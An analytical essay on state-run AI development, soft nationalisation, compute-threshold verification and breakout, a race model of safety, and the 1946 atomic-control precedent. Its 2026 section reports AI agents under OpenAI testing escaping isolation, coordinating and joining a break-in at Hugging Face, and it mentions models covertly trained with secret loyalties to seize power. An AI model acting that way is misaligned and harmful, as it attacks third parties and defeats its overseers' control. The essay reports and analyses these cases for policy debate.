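# State-run AI development and the enforcement of international limits on AI

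## What state control and verified limits on AI would mean

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. In 2026, private companies build these systems, which can write software, search for security flaws and carry out parts of scientific research. Some proposals would have governments build the most advanced systems themselves or direct the firms that do. Others would have governments agree on limits, usually a ceiling on the computing power used to train a model, and check each other's compliance. The success of both approaches depends on how states behave when they run dangerous programmes themselves and when they have signed agreements that reward cheating.

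### Degrees of state control

A government can control a technology without owning it. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?*, an analysis from June 2026, divides control into custody of the models, authority to release them, and decisions about who gets access. On this view, formal seizure of a company is the most extreme of many degrees of state control.

Licensing is near the other end of the range. A private firm owns the model and chooses what to build, but needs a permit to train or release a system above a certain size or capability.

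Soft nationalisation is the growth of government control over AI firms through contracts, equity stakes, security rules and vetoes, without full ownership. The Cairo Review sketches how this might happen in the United States. Officials first learn more about what firms are doing, through reporting duties, model evaluations and disclosure of large computing clusters. They then gain a say over particular deployments and the release of model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model. Later, firms do classified development work, and the government decides where hardware and electricity go. At that point a firm is much like an arms manufacturer, with private shareholders but little ability to refuse the government as a customer. Kalash (2026), in *Is the Age of Purely Private-Sector AI Coming to an End?*, emphasises money more. He counts equity stakes, subsidies and dependence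 on government purchases as nationalisation already under way, and cites reports that India may take a small share of the developer Sarvam AI in return for public support.

The line between soft nationalisation and state-run development is partly subjective, but the useful test is who decides what gets trained. If officials decide, the firm is doing state-run development, regardless of who owns it.

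A single national project would put a country's frontier AI work into one organisation. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), a research agenda on extreme risks from AI, describes three ways to set up such a project. The government could nationalise the existing developers, start its own project, or form a public-private partnership. The agenda leaves to future research the question of how the government would bring in the other developers or stop those that refused.

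*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) describes an international project run by a US-led partnership of allied governments and companies. The partners would not ban private frontier training, but suppliers would sell the most advanced chips to the partnership first, and perhaps later to nobody else, so private developers would either join or train only smaller models. The paper describes the resulting concentration as a move "from perhaps four projects to perhaps one". But a US-led alliance has no obvious place for China's developers, so there would probably still be at least two projects worldwide.

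### How far governments direct AI firms at the end of 2026

The leading American developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI, remain in the private sector. China's best-known developers, such as DeepSeek and Alibaba (which makes the Qwen models), are also commercial firms.

The US government formally asks little of AI developers. In an executive order of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), President Trump invited them to give the government access to their most capable models for up to 30 days before any wider release. Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models* traces the order to Anthropic's model Mythos, which had found thousands of previously unknown software vulnerabilities. Participation is voluntary, and section three of the order excludes mandatory licensing.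 The National Security Agency sets the classified threshold that determines which models are covered. Officials also help choose the "trusted partners" who receive a model early, and Mondaq's *White House Issues Executive Order On AI And Cybersecurity* notes that the order contains no criteria for that choice.

The government soon went beyond the text of the order. Less than two weeks later, Anthropic disabled two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for all customers after the government put export controls on them (DiMolfetta, *Anthropic suspends top AI models after U.S. export control order*, 2026). The restriction was temporary. In July, CNBC's *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026) cited two people familiar with the matter who said the administration had begun deciding which companies could use the newest models. A White House official denied that it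 approves releases. The administration finished its voluntary testing framework in August but had still not published it when CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* appeared in September. By October, Conner (2026) was calling the arrangement a de facto licensing system in *The Many Open Questions*. If he is right, the United States now has roughly the kind of system the order ruled out, and outsiders cannot read its terms.

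Ownership has changed less. According to Kalash, OpenAI has reportedly discussed giving the government a 5 percent stake. In June 2026, when The Wire China published *Are Government Stakes the Key to AI Sovereignty?*, China's state-backed National Artificial Intelligence Industry Investment Fund was reportedly close to investing in DeepSeek.

Beijing has less need than Washington to own shares in AI firms. Chinese officials already shape what firms do through model registration, cybersecurity reviews, procurement, control over computing resources and informal guidance, an approach the Cairo Review calls "state steering". A takeover would add little to that authority and might drive away the researchers who made the firms valuable. This is a judgement about Beijing's incentives, and the Review lists conditions that would change it, including a crisis over Taiwan.

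The American position may shift again soon. On 4 October President Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" under the director of national intelligence. Eastern Eye's *Trump's AI power move* describes it as a coordinating body that should report within 120 days, or by about the start of February 2027, on what role the government ought to play. Democrats won both houses of Congress in November, and *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) records promises by incoming committee chairs to investigate AI companies and chip sales.

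### Why proposed limits usually fall on computing power

Training adjusts an AI model's weights using enormous amounts of data. Inference is the use of the trained model to answer questions or carry out tasks for users. Both require vast amounts of arithmetic, and compute is the computing power they use. A FLOP (floating-point operation) is one arithmetic operation by a computer, and the total number of FLOP measures the size of a training run. A training threshold is a FLOP total above which an agreement requires developers to declare a run, submit it to monitoring or stop it.

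AI chips do this arithmetic, many operations at a time. Nvidia, an American company, is the dominant producer. A frontier training run takes thousands of chips with fast connections between them, so developers house the chips in data centres, large buildings that use a lot of electricity. Because chips differ in speed, analysts measure a mixed stock in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips with the same total computing power.

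The size of a training run is the number of chips, times the operations each chip performs per second, times the number of seconds. Suppose each chip achieves 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second in practice, which is about the right order of magnitude for an H100. Then 100,000 chips reach 10²⁶ FLOP in 29 days, and 10,000 chips reach it in 289 days. Having fewer chips therefore delays a developer but does not by itself keep the developer under a threshold.

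AI development also depends on data, algorithms and skilled people, but limits on those would be very hard to check, since anyone can copy a dataset or an algorithm. Chips are physical objects, and *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) bases its case for governing compute on this difference. Suppliers can withhold chips, large clusters of them are easy to notice, computing power can be measured, and a handful of companies control key steps in making the chips. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* adds that training a frontier model requires a great deal of compute, and that one company, TSMC of Taiwan, makes about 90% of the most advanced AI chips. The United States already uses this bottleneck to restrict China's access, and since October 2022 American companies have typically needed a licence to sell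 advanced chips there, according to NPR's *U.S. tightens controls on remote access to AI technology amid Nvidia fallout* (2026).

Sastry and colleagues acknowledge weaknesses in compute controls. Better algorithms get more capability out of the same compute, so a fixed threshold lets through stronger models every year. Some specialised models may be dangerous even at a small scale. Controls also give people a reason to get around them. NPR reported that Washington announced a rule in November 2026 against remote access to advanced chips, because Chinese companies could still remotely use chips they could not buy.

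Their paper seems too confident when it says that people can "easily" measure, report and verify computing power. This is true when the owner cooperates, but much less certain between rival states. The UN Scientific Advisory Board collected expert estimates of what it would take to develop verification devices inside the hardware. They range from two years and tens of millions of dollars to impossible.

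### Monitoring, verification and enforcement

Suppose two states, A and B, agree not to train any model with more than 10²⁶ FLOP and to report their large data centres to each other. A reports a site with 20,000 chips. This is now a declared site, meaning one that a state has reported and opened to monitoring.

Monitoring means collecting information about what a party is doing. B's inspectors count the chips, meters record the electricity, and B's satellites photograph the building. Verification is B's judgement about whether A is keeping the agreement. At the speed assumed above, 20,000 chips need about 145 days of continuous work to reach 10²⁶ FLOP. If the meters accurately show 200 days at full load, B knows that A could have crossed the threshold but not whether it did, because the same electricity could have trained several smaller models or run models for the public. Sastry and colleagues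 wrote in 2024 that most AI compute already went to inference. To find out, B needs evidence of what the chips were computing, which A may refuse to provide for fear of exposing commercial or military secrets. The UN Scientific Advisory Board calls this difficulty the transparency-security trade-off.

Enforcement is what B does once it has found a violation. It might protest, cut off trade, leave the agreement or do nothing. Governments can be good at the first two tasks but poor at enforcement, so a proposal that describes only sensors and inspectors is incomplete.

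B also has to worry about data centres it doesn't know exist. *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, which compares ten methods, treats unauthorised data centres as a separate kind of violation from unauthorised training. A would commit a covert violation if it trained on 10,000 chips at an undeclared site while claiming to comply. On the figures above, it would have to keep this secret for more than nine months.

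Breakout is a move from apparent compliance to the forbidden capability before others can respond. Suppose state A has 100,000 chips, all at declared sites and doing permitted work. It then sends the inspectors home and starts a forbidden run. State B notices at once and has 29 days to act before the run finishes. If B and its allies need two months to agree on sanctions, the agreement fails even though the monitoring worked and A had hidden nothing. A real run would need preparation and would probably take longer, but the outcome would still depend on whether the violator could finish before the others could act. This is why there is interest in limiting the number of chips a state may hold, as well as the size of a run. With fewer chips, a violator would need more time.

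### How state ownership bears on international limits

A government that merged its country's AI developers would end the race among them, but its race with other governments would continue and might get worse. The Cairo Review reports that Chinese analysts already take the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic over military use of the company's models as proof that Washington will put national security ahead of a company's safety commitments. American analysts often say that China's AI firms are effectively nationalised. Each side sees the other's controls as preparation for military use, and an openly state-run project would give both sides stronger evidence for that view.

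State ownership also means that a government must enforce the agreement on itself rather than on private developers. One reporting system that the UN Scientific Advisory Board calls promising relies on the government and the developer being separate. A developer notifies its government or an international body before training a highly capable model, and the company that supplies the computing power confirms the notice before granting access. The board also wants legal protection for employees who expose false claims. In a national project, the developer, the supplier of computing power and the government that receives the notice could all be the same body, and the employees would probably work under secrecy laws. Foreign inspectors would then be the only check on a false declaration.

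One advantage of state control is that a government with a single project has only itself to restrain. It needs no new statute and faces no lawsuit from a developer, and no company can hide a training run from it. If all the advanced chips went to that project, foreign inspectors would also have fewer owners to deal with. The government could stop a forbidden run with one order, though a rival government would still want its own way to confirm that the run had stopped.

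## The proposal for a single government AI project

Most discussion of putting a country's frontier AI work into one government project has taken place in the United States, where the best-known version began as a forecast. In June 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published *Situational Awareness*, a book-length essay on where AI was heading. He expected that by 2027 or 2028 the US government would have some kind of project to build AGI (Aschenbrenner, 2024). AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that matches or exceeds humans in all cognitive areas, and superintelligence means AI far beyond that level.

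Aschenbrenner thought superintelligence would bring a decisive economic and military advantage, and that China could still get it first. He also expected the last stretch of development to be too dangerous for any start-up to handle, because AI systems might improve very quickly and a failure could be catastrophic. In *IV. The Project*, the chapter on the government's role, he predicted that the leading labs would "voluntarily" merge (the ironic quotation marks are his). No such project exists at the end of 2026, though his forecast has two years left.

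### From a forecast to a bill in Congress

Also in 2024, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI (quoted in Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025, *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*). The Manhattan Project built the first atomic bombs during the Second World War. Some people want a single project so that developers can stop hurrying, but the commission wanted one to help the country develop AGI faster. A project with that purpose would not necessarily be any more careful than the companies.

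Hastings-Woodhouse also describes how a president might create such a project without buying any companies. Under the Defense Production Act, the executive can compel firms to accept national defence contracts and can control the distribution of materials and services. The government could use the Act to claim so much computing power that nobody else could train a frontier model. Whether the law allows this is contested, especially without approval from Congress and the courts.

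Most of the 2026 debate has been about who should own the AI companies rather than how many there should be. In June Senator Bernie Sanders proposed a one-time 50 percent tax on the largest companies, payable in stock. He argues in *The Public Should Own Half of the Big A.I. Companies* that the companies built their models on humanity's collective knowledge and so owe the public a share. A sovereign wealth fund would hold the stock and make payments to citizens. It would also have voting shares and equal representation on each board, which Sanders says would let the government block harmful decisions. Common Dreams reported the bill's introduction later that month in *Sanders Introduces Bill to 'Thwart Big Tech Oligarchs' Via 50% Public Stake*.

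Giving officials a veto over what the companies train would be a large step in soft nationalisation, but it would not create a single project, because the companies would still compete with each other.

President Trump has shown interest in a milder version. *Former AI czar calls Sanders' proposal for government equity a 'stupidity tax'* (Ma, 2026) describes preliminary talks about companies voluntarily giving shares to the government, which might pay the returns to households as dividends. Trump said people would like AI better if they shared in the profits.

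Others want to go further. In *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* (2026), Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders (not the senator) argue for a full takeover if investors lose faith in the two companies. In October the journalist Spencer Ackerman called for nationalisation without waiting for a market failure. In *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies* (2026), he compares AI to a weapon of mass destruction and says that "oligarchs" should not control it.

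Predictions vary widely. Alex Karp, who runs the software company Palantir, expects full nationalisation within two years, according to The Next Web's *Palantir's Karp says Sanders will regret only asking for 50%* (2026). OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has mused that AGI might be better as a government project, according to Slashdot's *AI CEOs Worry the Government Will Nationalize AI*, but Futurism quotes him as saying that nationalisation "doesn't seem super likely on the current trajectory". Fortune (2026) judged the Sanders bill unlikely to become law.

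### Whether one project would mean less racing

Companies that compete to build AGI have a reason to cut corners, since a rival may pull ahead while they work on safety. A single national project would have no domestic rival. Forethought's research note *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) accepts that this would reduce racing between Western developers but doubts that it would do so by much. Teams inside the project might still compete. Regulation could slow companies down without merging them. Competition can also improve safety, because companies look for faults in each other's systems, publish safety research to seem more responsible than their rivals, and try to sell safer products to customers who can tell the difference.

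The effect on China is harder to predict. A country with a long lead can slow down at the most dangerous moment without being overtaken, so a single project that pooled all of America's computing power and moved faster could reduce racing later. But China might respond by merging its own developers, perhaps more efficiently than the United States. It might also try harder to steal American models or to slow the project down, for instance by blockading Taiwan. Bureaucracy could slow the American project too. A government that had justified the project as a way to beat China would find it politically difficult to pause, even with a long lead.

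*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple mathematical model of this kind of race, in which n teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability drawn uniformly at random between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a safety level s, from 0 for no precautions to 1 for complete safety. Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus s, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

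A team gets a payoff of 1 if its own AI works and 0 if any team's AI causes a disaster. If a rival's AI works, the team gets 1 − e, where e is its enmity towards the rival. A team with e = 0 doesn't care whose AI works, while a team with e = 1 considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, and that all of them have chosen the same s. One team now considers lowering its safety by a small amount d. Its chance of winning rises by d/m. Each extra win is worth se, because the team gets an expected payoff of s where it would have got s(1 − e). The benefit is therefore d × se/m. The cost is the extra risk of disaster in the cases where the team would have won anyway. Those cases have probability 1/n, so the cost is d/n. Nobody has a reason to change course when the benefit equals the cost, which gives

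s = m/(ne), or 1 if the formula gives more than 1.

Increasing the number of teams (n) or the enmity between them (e) reduces safety (s), and only the product ne matters. If m = 1 and there are five firms with e = 0.4, then ne = 2 and s = 0.5, so the chance of disaster is one half. Suppose two national projects replace the firms, and each would regard the other's victory as a catastrophe, so that e = 1. Then ne is still 2 and the chance of disaster is still one half, because the increase in enmity offsets the reduction in the number of teams.

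These values of e are only illustrations, since nobody has measured enmity. In general, two states are safer than n firms if the states' enmity is less than n/2 times the firms' enmity. For example, if five firms have an enmity of 0.3, switching to two states is less safe when the states' enmity is above 0.75.

Armstrong and colleagues also give formulas for teams that know more about each other. With m = 1, they imply the following chances of disaster:

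| What each team knows | Five firms, e = 0.4 | Two states, e = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Only its own capability | 0.68 | 0.67 |
| Everyone's capability | 0.60 | 0.67 |

In the last row, the leader can see how far ahead it is and takes only as much care as its lead allows. Its safety level is its lead divided by e, up to a maximum of 1. The switch to two states now makes a disaster somewhat more likely. This row may be the most realistic, since companies publish test results and governments spy on each other.

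The model assumes that every team has the same enmity towards every other team, which favours the sceptics of nationalisation. The five firms above therefore have no special hostility towards foreigners, whereas real American developers already compete with Chinese ones. Suppose there are four developers, two in each country, with enmity 0.4 towards the domestic rival and 1 towards each foreign one. Their average enmity is 0.8, and the same reasoning gives s = 1/(4 × 0.8), or about 0.31. If each country merges its two developers, s rises to 0.5. So a national project looks good if companies already act on the hostility between their countries, but much less good if the project would create that hostility.

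The model also leaves out pooling, since it draws a merged project's capability from the same range as a single firm's. It doesn't allow a leader to pause or competitors to negotiate, although the paper recommends agreements as a way to escape the equilibrium. Two governments might reach an agreement more easily than a dozen companies would. I would therefore not use the model to predict the effect of nationalisation, but it refutes the argument that fewer competitors must mean less danger.

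Another option under the formula is to lower the enmity, e, while keeping the companies separate. A public fund that owned half of every company would gain about equally whichever one succeeded. If the fund's votes reduced the enmity between five firms from 0.4 to 0.2, s would rise from 0.5 to 1. Senator Sanders doesn't make this argument, and his plan would do nothing about enmity towards China, but it may do more to reduce racing between American companies than he claims.

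### Whether a government could keep the models secure

A rival that steals a model's weights gets the benefit of the training run without paying for it. *America's Superintelligence Project*, a 2025 report on how to set up and protect a national project, says that China has "almost certainly" penetrated every frontier lab. The report treats current security as intolerable. Hastings-Woodhouse cites a more cautious finding from the research organisation RAND that, without government help, companies may be unable to stop a determined state from stealing weights.

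A case from October 2026 illustrates the threat from insiders. The FBI arrested an OpenAI employee and accused him of hiding a recording device in an executive conference room, according to Asianet Newsable's *Corporate, State Espionage Are 'Realities' Of The AI Race*. The director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, cited the case as evidence of how far people will go to overtake the United States, but did not say that a foreign state was behind it.

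Forethought agrees that one project would probably be harder to steal from. It would have fewer security systems that could fail, more money to spend on them and access to the government's best protection. But it would also be a more valuable target, so attacks might come earlier and be more serious. A very large project would also give spies many employees and buildings to target. And the government could protect several companies, or require them to protect themselves, without merging them.

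Forethought concludes that centralisation would do more to stop weaker thieves than to stop China, which has the skill and motive to keep trying. This seems right to me, and it means the security argument supports government help much more clearly than it supports government ownership.

### Profit, accountability and concentrated power

The founders of both OpenAI and Anthropic feared what unrestrained corporate development would do. Schneier and Sanders argue that market incentives have since led both companies to protect the value of their investors' shares more than the public interest. If that is the main problem, a public owner might fix it. Ackerman objects to who sets the acceptable level of risk. He attacks a draft bill that Anthropic supports. By his account, it would let regulators block a model only if it threatened to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or to cause a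 billion dollars of damage. He describes this as permission to kill up to 50 people, which is unfair, since a threshold for blocking a release does not make smaller harms legal. But it is reasonable to ask why a company should help write the threshold for its own products.

Public ownership would not remove the financial motive. Under the Sanders plan, the fund would gain value as the companies grew and would make payments to citizens, so voters and politicians would have their own reason to oppose a pause. The problem is worse in Trump's version, because he presents the payments partly as a way to make AI popular.

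Some critics on the left have a different objection. Jacobin's *Don't Just Nationalize AI. Democratize It* (2026) warns that elites could keep control of a publicly owned industry. Jacobin's *The Socialist Case Against Nationalizing AI* (2026) goes further, describing AI as a tool for cheapening labour that would work the same way under public ownership. Schneier himself rejected the senator's plan in June in *Bernie Sanders' AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Plan*, although he and his co-author agreed that concentrated power was the most urgent risk from AI.

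Critics on the right worry more about the state. David Sacks, Trump's first AI adviser, or "czar", calls the trend "corporate-government fusion". Ma reports that Sacks fears a central government AI would watch citizens, rewrite history and make access to services depend on approved behaviour. Roytburg (2026) reports in *Billionaire Mike Bloomberg warns Trump's AI ownership plan* that Michael Bloomberg, the former mayor of New York, also invoked Orwell against Trump's ownership plan.

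Forethought gives a more detailed account of how one project would concentrate power. Competing developers have the expertise and the motive to expose each other's misconduct, and merging them would remove that check. A project without competitors would have little reason to sell its best systems, so everyone else would have weaker AI than the people in charge. The project would also be close to the president. A small group could more easily give the models secret loyalties, by covertly training them to serve particular people, and then use those models to seize permanent control.

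A well-designed project could reduce these dangers. It could let private companies adapt its models and compete to sell them, and a law could forbid it from lobbying or buying media companies. But the government could repeal or ignore such rules. Unlike a company in a competitive market, a state monopoly would not need the money from selling access, so it would sell access only while the rules required it.

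Adam Thierer, a scholar at the R Street Institute, objects mainly on grounds of innovation. His essay for the institute, *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), treats markets as a process of discovery, in which many companies try different ideas and customers reveal which ones work. He argues that officials would have to choose the winners in advance. He rejects government equity stakes as well as outright ownership, and predicts favouritism and regulatory capture, in which the regulated companies come to control the regulator. Khanna (2026), in *Who should own AI?*, similarly wants the state to act as a referee and to provide controlled settings for testing new tools.

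Loss of variety is a better argument against nationalisation than slower progress, which will not worry someone who thinks AI is advancing too fast. Less variety would affect safety research too. A single project might rely on one approach to controlling its models and have nobody outside to point out that the approach was failing.

A national project would probably employ many of the same people as today's companies, in the same data centres. Ganesh Sitaraman and Alex Pascal argued for publicly built systems in a Vanderbilt University paper, *The National Security Case for Public AI* (2024). Lockwood replied in *A critique of the call for public AI* (2024) that they were wrong to expect cheaper staff with a sense of mission, because the people who can build frontier AI are very expensive. He added that the public sector could not build the systems without private partners.

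Some proposals seek public control of AI without a public developer. Kim's *Why we need a TVA for AI* uses the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal body that expanded public control of hydroelectric power, as a model for managing computing capacity, electricity and data. It also mentions golden shares, which would let a government veto company decisions that threaten public safety. Because these ideas would leave several developers in place, they would keep some of the benefits of competition but also some of the racing between developers.

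### Forethought's verdict and the proposed safeguards

Forethought finds it "very unclear" whether centralisation would be good or bad. Its best guess is "probably net bad", because the concentration of power is a large and fairly predictable downside and the benefits are doubtful. Forethought expects a merger to intensify the race with China. It also expects regulation to control the worst racing between companies, and the government to be willing and able to secure several developers.

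Whether to centralise AI development in a single government project depends heavily on how likely one thinks AI is to escape human control. Forethought's researchers put the risk of catastrophe from misaligned AI, meaning AI that pursues goals its developers did not intend, below 10 percent. Someone who puts it at 50 percent could accept a greater danger of dictatorship in return for a modest reduction in racing. The researchers say they have not modelled this trade-off. They would also change their minds if only a centralised project could be secure, if regulating private companies proved hopeless, or if China lacked the chips to respond.

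Forethought rejects the argument that a single project is coming anyway. Rising training costs will reduce the number of developers, but if the revenue from AGI is more than double the cost of building it, two projects can both make money. The government can also get involved through defence contracts and partnerships. Forethought thinks the quality of either arrangement matters more than the number of projects. One of its suggestions is a central project that only does the initial training and safety testing, then shares models slightly behind its best with private companies. Another is to keep several developers but require a central body's approval before any of them trains a much more capable system.

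Hastings-Woodhouse asks how to make a centralised project less dangerous, without taking a position on whether to centralise. The first safety feature she proposes is fast reporting. Technical teams would report to the leadership at regular intervals, such as every quarter. They would also report whenever the project increased its computing power by a set amount or a model showed a capability on a list of dangerous ones. Urgent warnings could follow the example of CRITIC, an American system for sending critical intelligence to the president. In its first year, CRITIC cut the time for these messages to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one. Employees would have a protected way to dissent, with a representative to keep them anonymous.

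Both technical staff and leaders could order an emergency pause, and the project would have to show that its work was safe before each new stage. A board of technical experts would decide whether to train new models or give them wider permissions, and Congress would make the board's decisions binding. The project would have internal auditors and a separate team to estimate the probability of catastrophe. A geopolitics division would follow foreign projects and plan for crises, and another group would develop ways to verify international limits. The proposal also includes a plan for research done by AI systems, with limits on their authority.

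Most of these features deal with accidents. They do less to address a president who wants to misuse the project, although the geopolitics division would prepare for "internal power grabs". The board is the main protection, but it would work only if the president obeyed it. Forethought asks what would stop a project from ignoring its checks and balances once it had enormous power, and I don't think the seven features would.

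### How companies and the government behaved in 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on cybersecurity tasks broke into Hugging Face, a widely used platform for sharing AI models. Khaleej Times' *Trump names national intelligence chief* (2026) describes this as the first in a series of incidents in which OpenAI's systems escaped their constraints. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, investigated the break-in and reported in August that about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. According to OpenAI's technical report, the company worked out on 20 July, four days after Hugging Face disclosed the breach, that its agents were probably responsible.

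A company that takes a week to learn that its agents have attacked someone does not control them well. But the immediate failure was in isolation and monitoring, and a government laboratory can fail at those too, as has happened in state nuclear programmes.

Anthropic's conduct is better evidence for the argument about racing. In February it dropped a pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate, as Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. Under the new policy, it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. This resembles the last row of the table above, where the leader takes only as much care as its lead allows.

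After the break-in, the companies slowed down for a while. OpenAI announced in August that it had paused part of its training for two weeks, according to Axios's *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*. Anthropic wrote in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that it had paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. In September OpenAI stopped training its latest models after further incidents, and the Associated Press reported that it would resume only when confident in additional safeguards. So private companies can stop without waiting for their rivals, which pessimists about racing would not have predicted. But they stopped after things had gone wrong, and each company decided for itself when to start again.

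Some employees of AI companies are still worried. Ackerman cites Jacob Coxon, who left Anthropic and accused it and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives", and Evan Hubinger, a senior researcher who stayed at Anthropic but puts the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10 percent. Ackerman treats their warnings as a case for nationalisation. The warnings are a reason to want someone outside the companies to have a say, but the same researchers might be just as worried in a classified project and less free to say so.

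The government's response does not suggest that it would be a more cautious developer. On 29 September Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence (Trump's preferred name for AI). The Associated Press reported that the accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee at each company. It is voluntary. Khaleej Times describes it as a commitment by the companies to police themselves and reports that Trump called it "morally binding".

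Five days later Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force under Clayton. According to Townhall's *President Trump Names Jay Clayton As AI Czar* (2026), the force's other leaders are the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon's chief technology officer and the head of the federal personnel office, and the group reports to the president and his chief of staff. Its charter requires it to review how the government learns of AI breaches and to recommend better responses under existing authorities, according to Cybernews' *Trump announces "Super Intelligence Force" to ensure America dominates in AI*. Asianet Newsable reports that the force set up committees on incident reporting, critical infrastructure and law enforcement at its first meeting. Better incident reporting would be useful, and it resembles the first of Hastings-Woodhouse's safeguards, but the force has no equivalent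 of her board, which could refuse permission for a training run.

When he took the job, Clayton said that "the risk of not being first is high" and argued that leading would help the United States deal with the dangers, particularly those from its adversaries. He has also said that the country must "lead responsibly". But in the race model, an official who thinks second place is very dangerous has high enmity, and would be under pressure to take risks if a rival came close.

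The government acted quickly against a company in June, when it put export controls on two Anthropic models. If the purpose was safety, that is an argument for state control. But the administration had recently fought with Anthropic over the military use of its models, and Stimson Center's *We Can't Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* describes the worry that officials could use safety tools to discipline companies that displease them. A single national project would leave no independent company to object to such actions.

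These events weaken one premise of Forethought's case against centralising, that regulation could probably control racing between companies. In 2026 the US government mostly relied on promises. But this does little to strengthen the case for a national project, because the same government would run it. Forethought similarly noted in 2024 that good regulation and a good central project would both require the US government to do its job well.

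## Atomic energy in government hands after 1945

Atomic energy is the closest precedent for keeping a dangerous technology out of private hands. The US Army ran the Manhattan Project during the war. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 then gave a civilian agency, the Atomic Energy Commission, a monopoly on fissionable material, the uranium and plutonium used in bombs. Companies such as General Electric operated many of the plants as contractors, but the government owned the plants and decided what they made. Congress had an easier task than a government that nationalised AI would have, because there was no private atomic industry to take over.

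In the same year, the United States proposed that national governments give up the dangerous parts of the technology too, and hand them to an international body.

### Why the Acheson-Lilienthal report rejected inspection alone

In January 1946 the US Secretary of State asked a committee under his deputy, Dean Acheson, how the world might control atomic energy. The committee passed the question to five consultants, chaired by David Lilienthal, who ran the Tennessee Valley Authority. The others were the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer and three industrial executives. Historians usually call the result the Acheson-Lilienthal report.

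In *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy*, Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues (1946) unanimously rejected a ban on atomic weapons policed by inspectors, the idea they had started with seven weeks earlier. Their main technical reason was that peaceful and military programmes share most of their steps. A reactor that generates power can also make plutonium, so inspectors would have to work out what its owner meant to do with the plutonium, and the owner could lie.

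The inspectors would also need to know as much as the people they were inspecting, because they would not know how to look for a factory that worked on a principle they had never heard of. But an agency that only inspected would fall behind the science. The consultants doubted that good scientists would join it, and thought that a job of audits and suspicion would attract the kind of men who had joined the Prohibition squads.

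The consultants cited an estimate that a single diffusion plant, a factory that enriches uranium, would need 300 inspectors. The inspectors would check meters and accounts, question staff of every rank, and keep track of where the country's scientists, probably including students, worked. The consultants expected Americans to find this as obnoxious as anyone else would. They also thought that mutual suspicion would cause cheating, since a government that fears a rival's secret programme has a reason to start its own.

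The consultants' alternative was an Atomic Development Authority, which would own or lease the world's uranium and thorium. It would run the refineries, the enrichment plants and the reactors that made plutonium, and only it could do research on atomic explosives. Countries and companies could do safer work under licence, such as using radioactive tracers in medicine and running small research reactors. They could also run some power stations on "denatured" fuel that was hard to turn into a bomb. The consultants thought a country that diverted this fuel would need two or three years to make a few weapons.

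Ownership by the Authority would make violations much easier to recognise. If only the Authority may mine uranium, any other uranium mine is a violation, and inspectors don't have to find out where the ore is going, as they would if countries could mine for peaceful purposes. The same approach would apply to any technology with an identifiable dangerous step. The Authority would still need inspectors to look for secret mines, but they would belong to an organisation that ran mines itself and knew what to look for.

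The idea depended on uranium being rare. The consultants believed that rich deposits occurred only under special geological conditions, so the Authority would have a limited area to watch. *The Race to Nonproliferation* (Summerscales, 2026), a history published by Los Alamos National Laboratory, explains that by the 1950s uranium had proved more abundant and controlling the mines was no longer workable. The plan would therefore have lost its main physical bottleneck within about a decade. An AI agreement that relies on a handful of chip manufacturers carries a similar risk, although creating a new chip industry is much harder than opening a new mine.

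*The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* also proposed spreading the Authority's plants and stockpiles around the world so that no country would gain too much by seizing those on its own soil. The United States would hand over its knowledge and plants in stages, and could keep making bombs at first. Acheson's committee estimated that the earliest disclosures would save a capable country at most one year of a five-year bomb programme. But the report acknowledged that the Americans would eventually have to give up nearly everything that put them ahead.

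### Baruch's changes and the Soviet reply

President Truman chose Bernard Baruch, an adviser to earlier presidents, to present the plan to the new UN Atomic Energy Commission on 14 June 1946. Baruch kept the Authority but loosened the wording to give it "managerial control or ownership" of dangerous activities. His larger changes concerned punishment. In *The Baruch Plan*, Baruch (1946) asked for penalties as immediate and certain as possible for offences such as possessing a bomb, seizing the Authority's plants or obstructing its staff. Under his plan, no country could use its veto in the UN Security Council to escape them.

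Baruch wanted fast enforcement because he worried about breakout. He estimated that a country that seized one of the Authority's plants could build a bomb within 12 months, or sooner if it had prepared in secret. A long argument in the Security Council would use up the warning time. This is a good reason to remove the veto, but punishing the Soviet Union would still have required other countries to blockade it or go to war.

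The United States would stop making bombs and dispose of its stock only after the controls were working.

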